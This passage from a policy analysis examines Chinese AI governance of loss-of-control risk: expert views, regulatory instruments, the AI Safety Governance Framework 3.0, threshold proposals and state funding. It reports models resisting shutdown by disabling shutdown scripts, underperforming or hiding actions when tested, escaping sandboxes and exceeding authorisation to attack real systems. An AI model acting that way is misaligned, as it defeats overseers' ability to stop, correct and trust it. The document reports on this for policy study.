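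Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, has a more formal role as chair of the state's expert committee on AI governance, according to The Economist. In August 2026 he discussed runaway AI on Shanghai television, in an interview summarised in Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住"刹车"？* (2026), whose title asks how to hit the brakes. He is most alarmed by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He said the danger would become uncontrollable past some threshold, and argued that much about AI remains unknown, whereas people understood what nuclear weapons would do. He suggested technical red lines modelled on the rules against nuclear proliferation, and wanted governments and companies to work on them as partners rather than as cat and mouse.

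Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that trains large models. In Shanghai he described a system for testing models throughout their life cycle, covering how agents behave and use tools as well as what they say. Triolo considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but he found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before launch or that its findings automatically affect the regulator's decisions.

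Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has come closest to presenting a stop mechanism to the regulator, the CAC. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. According to AI Safety in China, the report discussed loss of control as AI nears superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It proposed international emergency procedures under which countries would suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. About 40 experts contributed. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

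Others want to bring the idea into Chinese law and security policy. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the State Council suspend development of AI that could threaten human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He concedes that China's lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argued in a Party-run journal that existential risk belongs on the national security agenda. If officials accepted that argument, runaway AI would become the responsibility of ministries like Chen's.

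These experts plainly have access to the state, but it is harder to prove that they have changed officials' views. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, credit the experts themselves with creating the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the association has limited resources and that a coalition lets the government raise the standing of several experts without choosing between rival institutes. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo, has the best-documented access, but he rarely discussed large models in public before that lecture.

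Insiders matter more in China than they would elsewhere. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes how little open opposition there is to "control, not consent". The government faces little public pressure, so advice from trusted experts may be the main way it hears fears of runaway AI. Censors have also let Xue, Lu and others express these fears in official media, so the leadership apparently does not consider them subversive.

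Yicai doesn't treat concern about losing control of AI as settled policy either. Its editorial *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), published a month after the outlet's interview with Xue, divided worries about AI into fear of losing control and fear of disorder in daily life. It compared the first to the anxiety that steam engines and cars once caused, and said it was no reason to slow development. It called on the government to concentrate on who owns data and who is liable when a personal agent causes harm.

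The scientists have also changed their emphasis. At the London meeting of the International Dialogues in April 2026, Yao, Zhang and their colleagues warned that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). Their joint statement called for cooperation against cyberattacks and biological misuse. The change may only reflect which danger seemed closest, but Graylin expected Chinese officials to accept this kind of proposal.

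### Why a state institute ranked loss of control low

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that helps write standards and test models. In November 2025 it published a report on AI safety that ranked risks by how severe and likely the harm would be and how mature the technology is.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
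|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

CAICT gave chatbot leaks higher priority than a danger it considered far more severe. That is defensible for assigning inspectors, who can fix a leak today. It works badly for a danger that takes years to prepare for, because the priority rises only once the technology is mature, when it may be too late to prepare. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

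The report discussed models that resist alignment, meaning attempts to make them follow human intentions, so the ranking did not come from ignorance. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that the report listed "value alignment lapses" among unknown risks, and identified authors from the industry and public security ministries as well as CAICT. But CAICT's testing had moved towards more immediate problems. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". An update in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

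By October 2026, CAICT's experiments had weakened the grounds for the low ranking. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote that its researchers had reproduced some of the misbehaviour that foreign laboratories were reporting. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. When blocked from their goal, models might widen the scope of their actions without being told to.

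Hu cautioned that some of the evaluations had switched off the safeguards that protect the public, and that the incidents did not show AI to be generally out of control or to have a will of its own. Hu still wanted independent tests before highly autonomous models are released, new tests whenever a model gains tools or permissions, and controls that can halt a task midway. The article contained no new ranking. An agent that exceeds its permissions is still far from one that nobody can stop, but "low likelihood" is hard to defend for behaviour that the institute has produced in its own tests.

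### Would a controlling Party fear autonomous AI?

Officials could mean both runaway AI and threats to Party rule. An AI system that evades its operators also evades censors and the police, so a Party that tolerates no rival centre of power has strong reason to fear it. On this view, officials should end up wanting the same thing whether their concern began with dissent or with runaway AI.

The Party's desire to protect its rule is real, but it does not reliably lead to caution about frontier development. A regulator looking for disloyal speech would approve a model that answered all 2,000 political questions correctly, no matter how it behaved as an agent. A Party that wants control over society also has reasons to want more capable AI. The State Council's AI+ plan, as Cowhig describes it, includes AI for public safety and law enforcement. Officials who hand such work to AI to govern more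 tightly could cause a passive loss of control.

Political control can also slow AI development. In 2023 Beijing softened its generative AI rule when the draft proved unworkable, and Kristy Loke writes in Asia Society's report that the State Council wanted narrow prohibitions that would not deter good-faith innovation. Developers still find the rules burdensome, according to Graylin, so the Party does accept some delay for political control, but only a limited amount, even though it has feared losing that control for decades. It would probably need strong evidence before accepting more delay for a danger that its own experts ranked medium to low a year ago.

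An accident in China might supply that evidence. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network and resisted shutdown, Chen's officers and Zeng's colleagues would worry about the same system. The escape that alarmed the *People's Daily* happened at an American company, and the newspaper could use it to promote Chinese models.

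## Has the concern produced rules that bind frontier developers?

The concern has produced barely any rules that bind frontier developers. China has AI rules that companies must obey, but the tests a model must pass before its public launch mainly cover the content it produces and its treatment of users. The official texts that describe AI escaping human control are mostly guidance that companies don't have to follow.

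The Third Plenum's promise of a supervision system has so far led to several instruments, some with much more force than others. Regulators' clearest power to keep a product off the market still comes from a generative AI rule that predates the promise.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who has to act | Wording on loss of control | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023), with a testing standard (2025) | Binding rule; the standard is formally "recommended" | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Not among the 31 risks tested | No registration, so no lawful launch |
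| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Guidance | Nobody | Explicit in all three versions | No penalty, though regulators may measure companies against it |
| National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) | Party and government plan | Officials | Only "artificial intelligence security" incidents in general | No duty on developers |
| Emergency-response guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Practice guide | Providers of AI services | None | No penalty of its own |
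| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (October 2025) | National law | The state | None | No duty on developers |
| Ethics-review measures (April 2026) | Ministerial measures | Universities, institutes and companies | None reported | A project should not start without review; no penalty reported |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Joint guidelines from the CAC and other agencies | Developers of agents | "Operational loss of control" listed as a risk | No penalty reported |

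### What the filing process tests

Since August 2023, the CAC's registration and testing rules have applied to public generative AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps. The company first submits documents showing that it used compliant training data, followed the data-labelling rules, and has a plan for monitoring the model in use. The model then has to pass tests for the 31 risks in the 2025 standard.

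Those risks fall into five groups: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability of service. Loss of control is not among them, so a model could pass every test without anyone checking whether it would copy itself to another server.

The T in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, but companies have to meet it in practice because it sets out the assessment that the binding rule requires. A recommended text in China can therefore have practical force once regulators tie it to a mandatory procedure.

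In February 2024 the standards committee, TC260, published an earlier version of these requirements that told developers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. It mentioned AI that replicates itself, writes malware or helps to make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues treat this passage as a precedent for adding tests for such dangers now. But it also gives reason for less hope, because the drafters considered self-replication and still did not require companies to test for loss of control. They may have left it out because there was no agreed way to test for it, which would have made the requirement hard to enforce.

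The filing process also leaves out much of what a frontier laboratory does. According to AI Safety in China, Chinese legal scholars and co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote in *Science* in 2025 that the country's AI rules focus on companies providing AI services and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. On that account, a laboratory can train a stronger model, use it internally and publish its weights without filing anything. The scholars thought this approach had been good for innovation, but suggested more caution with frontier models because misuse could pose "extreme risks".

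### Three versions of the framework

Officials have written most about loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 drafts under CAC guidance and has updated every September. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers.

The 2024 version already contained a loss-of-control scenario, so the 2026 version did not introduce it. The drafters wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. They said only that nobody could rule this out, according to The Straits Times.

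In version 2.0, from September 2025, the drafters added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence as a possible cause of loss of control. They also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

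Version 2.0 also warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here, people lose control of dangerous knowledge, which a model has absorbed in training and passes on to whoever asks. This can happen even when the model is fully obedient. Counting every use of "loss of control" would therefore overstate how much the drafters worry about runaway AI.

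TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC's own data and technology centre helped to write it, so the regulator can't easily dismiss the text as outside opinion. The main change is that the framework no longer treats loss of control as only a future scenario. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already accelerating its own progress as models optimise and improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the technology will outrun what humans can foresee and control.

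A box on page 4 describes misbehaviour that the industry has reported:

- Some models received an instruction to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script, and carried on with their task.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better result.
- Some broke out of an isolated environment to raise their test scores and intruded into real outside systems.

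The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes a model harder to control or interrupt, and makes safety tests harder to trust. This is loss of control in the ordinary sense and has nothing to do with dissent.

In 2024, Chinese regulators treated AI escaping control as a risk arising from how people apply AI. Version 3.0 instead lists a model's refusal to obey users among the "inherent" risks of the technology, and a wider escape from human control among the "derivative" ones. It is unclear whether Xi meant the same thing when he referred to "inherent" risks in July.

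In the same document, however, the drafters call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). They promise to be tolerant of research and to allow supervised trials, known as sandboxes, in which developers may make and correct mistakes. On catastrophic risk they ask for research into shared norms, and the guiding principles contain nothing like a duty to stop development.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, agreed in a state television interview that the framework is not mandatory, but compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A developer that ignores it therefore takes some risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

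But the framework is only useful if someone can test whether models meet it. In a broadcast report on the launch, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and for how well a model's safeguards hold up. Another official described a planned mix of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. If regulators cannot yet test safeguards routinely, they are probably some way from testing whether a model would resist being switched off.

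### Emergency planning

Xi's April 2025 request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response has led to more concrete work. Two months before the request, the National Emergency Response Plan had listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that call for broad monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a natural disaster.

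That may be too generous. The list also includes data security, and the plan doesn't specify what counts as an AI security incident. TC260's emergency-response guidelines of September 2025, which AI Safety in China summarised, are more detailed. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grade each incident by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the most serious of the four levels, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second. The newsletter found brief references in the guidelines to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control.

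When Chinese experts had to specify what counts as an AI emergency, they described accidents and attacks that already happen. If a model copied itself from a laboratory's servers to a rented data centre, the company would probably have to report it as some kind of cyberattack, even though it had no obvious attacker.

The guidelines could still help in such a case. They call for companies to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators. Containment can mean suspending a service or retraining the model. If an agent misbehaves but can still be shut down, a company that has rehearsed these steps for rumours and data leaks should be able to shut it down faster.

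### Law, ethics review and agents

The Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of these instruments but gives developers the least direction. In October 2025 the legislature revised it for the first time since it took effect in 2017 and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and oversight. The article is in a chapter on what the state should promote, and AI Safety in China concluded that it creates no new obligations for developers.

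The ethics-review measures of April 2026 are potentially more important because they require review before research begins. The industry ministry and nine other bodies ordered universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to conduct these reviews. AI Safety in China noted that an earlier draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final text dropped this qualification. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. An institution may hire a service centre to do its reviews, but the same centre may not do both reviews for one project.

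An ethics committee that asks the right questions could hold up a training run over doubts about whether the model can be controlled, which the filing process cannot do. But it is unclear whether the committees will ask those questions. Two state-linked institutes, including CAICT, are still writing the standards for assessing ethical risk and for the skills reviewers need. Committee members will also often be judging their own employer's most valuable project. If they answer to the chief executive, they can advise against a training run but would need unusual courage to block it.

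The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 come closer to the subject. Developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Users are to keep the final say over decisions an agent makes by itself. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" (an agent going wrong while it is running) as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. These sensible product requirements would make an agent easier to stop, but they don't limit how capable a model a laboratory may build.

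More detailed standards are planned. A 90-page TC260 report in the spring of 2026 identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next year or two. Most of the report concerns everyday failures such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. AI Safety in China interpreted the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene as showing some concern about loss of control. If regulators attach these standards to a compulsory procedure, as they did with the generative AI standard, the limits would become binding.

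### The AI law that does not exist yet

China has no general AI law. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 indicated that one was being drafted, but officials have since sounded less definite. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. A month later, Chen Yixin wanted a law covering AI's whole life cycle, from research onwards. Such a law would fill the gap that the filing process leaves before a public launch.

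Scholars have been more willing than officials to put extreme risks into legal language. The best-known draft comes from Zhou Hui's group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to AI Safety in China, its third version, from March 2025, would require licenses for high-risk uses of AI and protect whistleblowers who report major dangers, including the deliberate distortion of safety assessments. In early 2026 the group outlined a fourth version, which would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by a loss of control. It would extend the same duties to agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published similar ideas at about the same time, and AI Safety in China thought the two groups might be converging.

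None of these proposals has official status, and some people oppose a general law. In April 2026, a third group of scholars published a 13-page "basic law", and state media carried two articles against unified legislation. One argued that "conditions are not ripe". The objection was that a systematic law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. This argument is reasonable, and lawyers elsewhere make it too. It also suits officials who want to be able to revise their guidance every year, and companies that want room to interpret it.

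### No point at which a developer must stop

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing finds that its new model disables its own shutdown script in one test out of fifty. The laboratory can keep using the model for its own research, because the filing process covers only public services. If the *Science* paper is right about the exemption for open-source models, the laboratory can also publish the weights. To launch a chatbot, it has to pass tests for 31 risks, none of which is about shutdown. Page 4 of the framework describes the problem quite accurately, but the framework doesn't oblige the laboratory to do anything about it. An ethics committee might object if it learned of the result and had the authority to act on it.

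Regulators could bind frontier developers with a rule that requires them to stop training or delay release once a model crosses a threshold. The threshold could be set by capability (what a model can do in tests) or by compute (how much processing power went into training it). Zhang and colleagues identify no such rule in their survey of China's AI regulation, and their main recommendation is to add capability thresholds. The nearest official equivalent is the framework's system for grading risks, which is guidance, like the rest of the framework. It considers where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

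Regulators already use numerical limits, such as the pass marks in the generative AI standard, but they have applied them mainly to content. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for developers that covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release.

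Enforcement is harder to assess from outside. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor AI Safety in China reports a case in which a regulator punished a developer or held back a model over loss-of-control risk. Such cases may still have occurred, since a regulator can delay an application without explaining why, and the company has good reason to keep quiet.

The closest public case involved OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database had already pointed to the dangers of an agent that runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can use outside resources. The authorities then restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and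 government agencies.

Officials restricted OpenClaw within weeks and were willing to give up some convenience to do so. But they cited data security as the reason, and that concern alone would probably have been enough to prompt the restrictions. The Ministry of State Security warned in its guidance that OpenClaw might spread misinformation. The restrictions applied to organisations using the agent and did not require any developer to build or release anything differently.

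### A proposal to make thresholds compulsory

In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, proposed that developers adopt frontier safety policies to fill the gap. They published a revised version of the proposal in June 2026. In such a policy, a company commits to test its models for dangerous abilities, names the level of ability that would be too dangerous without extra protection, and sets out what it will do when a model reaches that level. Western laboratories began introducing these policies voluntarily in 2023.

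The proposal is original in tying its measures to a law Chinese officials already use. China's Emergency Response Law divides any emergency into four phases, and the proposal assigns measures to each.

1. In *prevention and preparedness*, developers write their safety policies, agree on common tests and set up channels for warning the government.
2. During *monitoring and early warning*, they test models regularly, while data centres watch for signs of an AI system copying itself.
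3. *Response and rescue* means suspending access to a dangerous model, including the developer's own access. Data centres can cut off the hardware it needs to spread.
4. For *recovery and reconstruction*, companies investigate what went wrong without looking for someone to blame, and rehearse past incidents so that staff remember what to do.

The paper mainly emphasizes the first two phases. It compares its approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. It also cites the agency that monitors seismic activity and issues early earthquake warnings. That comparison makes the idea sound familiar to officials, presumably by design, but an AI system, unlike an earthquake, may behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored.

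They would change both steps of the filing process. A company would have to include in its filing a safety policy that sets several danger thresholds above the current model's abilities, with a plan for each. The model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risks as well as the existing 31. Regulators could borrow the new tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They could let companies choose the thresholds or set them centrally.

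The authors support their case by comparing China with three other jurisdictions, all of which already expect something like this from the largest developers.

| Rules | Status | What developers are to do | Example of a reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Define risk tiers by what models can do, including at least one that no current model has reached | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
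| California's SB 53 | Law, in effect since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developer's control | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Publish and carry out a similar framework, covering misuse and loss of control | 72 hours for safety incidents |

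China is behind on this comparison, though by less than the table might suggest. California lets developers choose their own thresholds and does not forbid training a model above a certain level. The state can penalise developers for failing to publish a framework or follow it, but the maximum penalty is one million dollars, or three million in New York for repeat violations, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing power. Still, a Californian laboratory is legally required to write down what would make it hold back and to follow what it wrote, while Chinese filing rules do not require such a document.

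Voluntary policies have also proved fragile. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should put such commitments into law. That follows if the competing companies are all in one country, because a law would bind them all. A law helps less if a rival is abroad, and Beijing could use Anthropic's reasoning to explain why Chinese laboratories should not stop first.

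The authors also acknowledge that safety policies work best for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that companies may under-report when they assess themselves. The proposal relies on the filing process, which examines a model shortly before public launch, when the developer has already trained it and may have been using it for months. A safety policy could cover training and use before launch, but regulators would have to check that the company had followed it during those stages.

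They would also need someone competent to judge the results. China has made some progress on this. In February 2026 CAICT added loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, reversing the previous year's narrowing. However, the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. In March TC260 created a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who is in charge of drafting China's AI safety standards and also runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose tests Zhang and colleagues recommend. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". According to AI Safety in China, TC260's priorities for 2026 include agents, safeguards, AI companions and the grading of AI applications, but not tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities.

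## How does state money for AI capability compare with money for AI safety?

The Chinese state spends far more on making AI more capable than on keeping it under control. By a rough estimate, China's spending on frontier model safety research equals between 0.5% and 4.5% of what a single national AI fund can invest each year, and that fund is only a small part of the state's support for AI. The range is wide because there is no reliable total for either kind of spending. Officials announce capability funding in large round numbers that overlap and may exceed actual spending. Safety money is scattered through research grants, university salaries and the budgets of institutes that also build models.

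A large safety budget would count as restraint even if no regulator ever stopped a laboratory.

### Announced, committed and spent

In January 2025 the Bank of China, one of the largest state-owned lenders, promised 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) over five years to AI companies and their suppliers. That total is a poor measure of state subsidy, because the package mixes loans, bonds and share purchases, and companies have to repay loans. The state subsidizes companies only if the bank lends more cheaply, or to riskier borrowers, than a private lender would.

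Two months later the NDRC, the economic planner, announced a national venture capital guidance fund of about the same size. The government puts up part of the money in a guidance fund and tries to attract the rest. The NDRC hoped to attract close to 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over 20 years. AI will share the money with other advanced technologies, such as quantum computing and hydrogen.

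The chip fund's money is firmer. In May 2024, the finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned investors set up the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known in the industry as the Big Fund. Its capital is 344 billion yuan, which the investors committed but did not pay in at once. The six largest state banks pledged 114 billion yuan between them and expected to pay it in over about ten years. Some of the chips will go into phones and cars.

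The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. The third phase of the chip fund pledged nearly all of that, so adding the two funds together counts the same money twice.

Local governments have their own schemes. Shanghai created a 22.5 billion yuan AI fund in 2024 and a year later offered 600 million yuan in vouchers that reduce what companies pay to rent computing power. The vouchers are the clearest subsidy here because companies owe nothing in return. But companies have to rent computing power to use them, so even the 600 million yuan is the most Shanghai would spend on them, not necessarily what it will spend.

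| Source | Amount (yuan) | Status | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | 1 trillion over five years | Announced | Loans, bonds and shares for AI companies and suppliers |
| National venture capital guidance fund | About 1 trillion over 20 years | Target, including private money | Advanced technology in general |
| Chip fund, third phase | 344 billion | Committed, paid in over years | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
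| National AI fund | 60 billion | Committed, mostly by the chip fund | AI companies |
| Shanghai AI fund | 22.5 billion | Committed | AI companies, mainly local |
| Shanghai computing vouchers | 600 million | Announced | Rented computing power |
| National AI fund's stake in DeepSeek, June 2026 | 1 billion | Invested | One frontier developer |

The amounts fall quickly as the spending gets closer to frontier laboratories. This fits Chan (2026), *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, which the Brookings Institution researcher gave to a US congressional committee. He describes a "full-stack approach", running from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications, and says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Much of the capability money therefore supports the frontier only indirectly. Laboratories still benefit from cheaper chips and data centres,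 even if officials intended them for factories.

### One billion yuan for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's 2026 fundraising illustrates the difference between reported and invested money. Its founder, the hedge fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, had refused outside capital for years. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the chip fund was leading a round of up to $7.35 billion and that the company's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government. The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* suggested that DeepSeek might be turning from a "self-funded outlier" into a "state-backed national champion", though the round had not yet closed.

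When DeepSeek's funding round closed in June, the state's share was small. The Information reported that the company had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). According to the finance site JRJ, which relayed the details in Chinese, the national AI fund had put in 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total. Liang was expected to contribute 20 billion yuan, the technology company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. At a valuation of more than $50 billion, the state's 1 billion yuan would have bought roughly 0.3% of DeepSeek.

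The state's AI fund got better terms than the other investors. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, have no votes, and cannot sell for five years. The AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek and kept its voting rights, and JRJ adds that it is exempt from the five-year rule.

A holding of that size cannot outvote Liang. The state may value it more for the recognised place it gives among the owners, and a company as prominent as DeepSeek would probably listen to Beijing anyway. The AI fund could use its position to ask for safety tests or a slower release, but the reported terms cover votes, board seats and the right to sell. Jiang (2026) writes in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he was pursuing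 artificial general intelligence. The AI fund presumably knew this when it invested. Chan may still be right about policymakers' aims, since Beijing could back DeepSeek for the models it makes now and treat the longer-term ambition as Liang's own affair.

DeepSeek sought more money from investors in the autumn. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported in October that the company had raised its fundraising target twice. The Information reported in *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* that the total was nearly $16 billion and that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The 2% share from June is therefore no longer a reliable estimate of how much of DeepSeek's new money comes from the state.

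Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that the October money was for model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment. An analyst it cites believed DeepSeek was already training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion by next year. State investors helped to fund a round whose stated purpose was growth, though DeepSeek could spend some of the money on safety, because training and recruitment budgets can also cover safety researchers.

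American politicians describe the state's role as larger. In 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee, investigating jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that leading Chinese developers were absorbing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Both committees were arguing for an American alternative to Chinese open models, so they had a reason to stress state backing. DeepSeek's June funding round fits their description poorly, since nearly all the money attributed to named investors came from the founder and private companies. But subsidised computing power could matter more than shareholdings, and it would not appear in any funding round.

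### A safety institute without a budget

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, so it is the obvious place to look for a national safety budget. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that the association did not appear to have its own budget, dedicated staff or research teams. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua University, and its website seemed to be only in English.

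The association's origin helps explain this. Britain and the United States announced the first two government institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and some Chinese scientists publicly supported a Chinese equivalent at a conference in Beijing in June 2024. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutions, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. That September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations naming a national network.

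The association finally appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its members are universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research bodies under the industry ministry. They already had staff and premises, so the government could support the association without creating a new agency or finding much new money.

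The last group includes the China Center for Information Industry Development, which coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's trade body. It has little background in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent development interests among the many safety specialists. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while the English name reverses the order.

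Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the association in Paris, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government she meant but thought it might be the NDRC. The NDRC's support would be promising because it has influence over funding. At the launch, the association, which had no apparent budget, circulated a document encouraging countries to invest more in safety research.

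The association has so far been most visible at international meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI. A plenary can draw attention to safety, but it costs very little compared with testing a frontier model.

### Where the safety money is

State money for safety mostly reaches the institutions behind the association. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, works like a safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to test Chinese models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, have also done substantial testing. CAICT tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

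These institutions' total budgets would not show how state money is divided between capability and safety. The Shanghai laboratory also builds models, so a researcher there might spend the morning improving a model's reasoning and the afternoon trying to break its safeguards. Both jobs use the same computers. If the city government gave the laboratory another 100 million yuan, an accountant could record all of it as AI research without identifying the share spent on safety.

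Research grants are also hard to classify as capability or safety spending. The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, distributes more than 30 billion yuan a year across all the sciences, and the science ministry funds larger national projects. Either may support safety work through a grant for trustworthy AI, robustness or machine learning in general. A project called "trustworthy large models" could be about stopping an agent from deceiving its operator or making a hospital chatbot more accurate.

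The spending is also hard to compare because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Concordia AI, found that influential industry associations had set up AI safety projects but concentrated on content and data security. Zhou Bowen's standards group on AI safety has vice-chairs from the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology, according to AI Safety in China. If Beijing gave these bodies a large new safety budget, most of it might go to work unrelated to loss of control.

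Spending by private laboratories is also missing. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered ByteDance's new safety department. The company, not the state, pays the department's staff, though a company that receives computing vouchers can more easily afford them. In China as elsewhere, private developers may well spend more on safety than the government does, and some of that money goes toward complying with the censorship rules.

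### Counting papers

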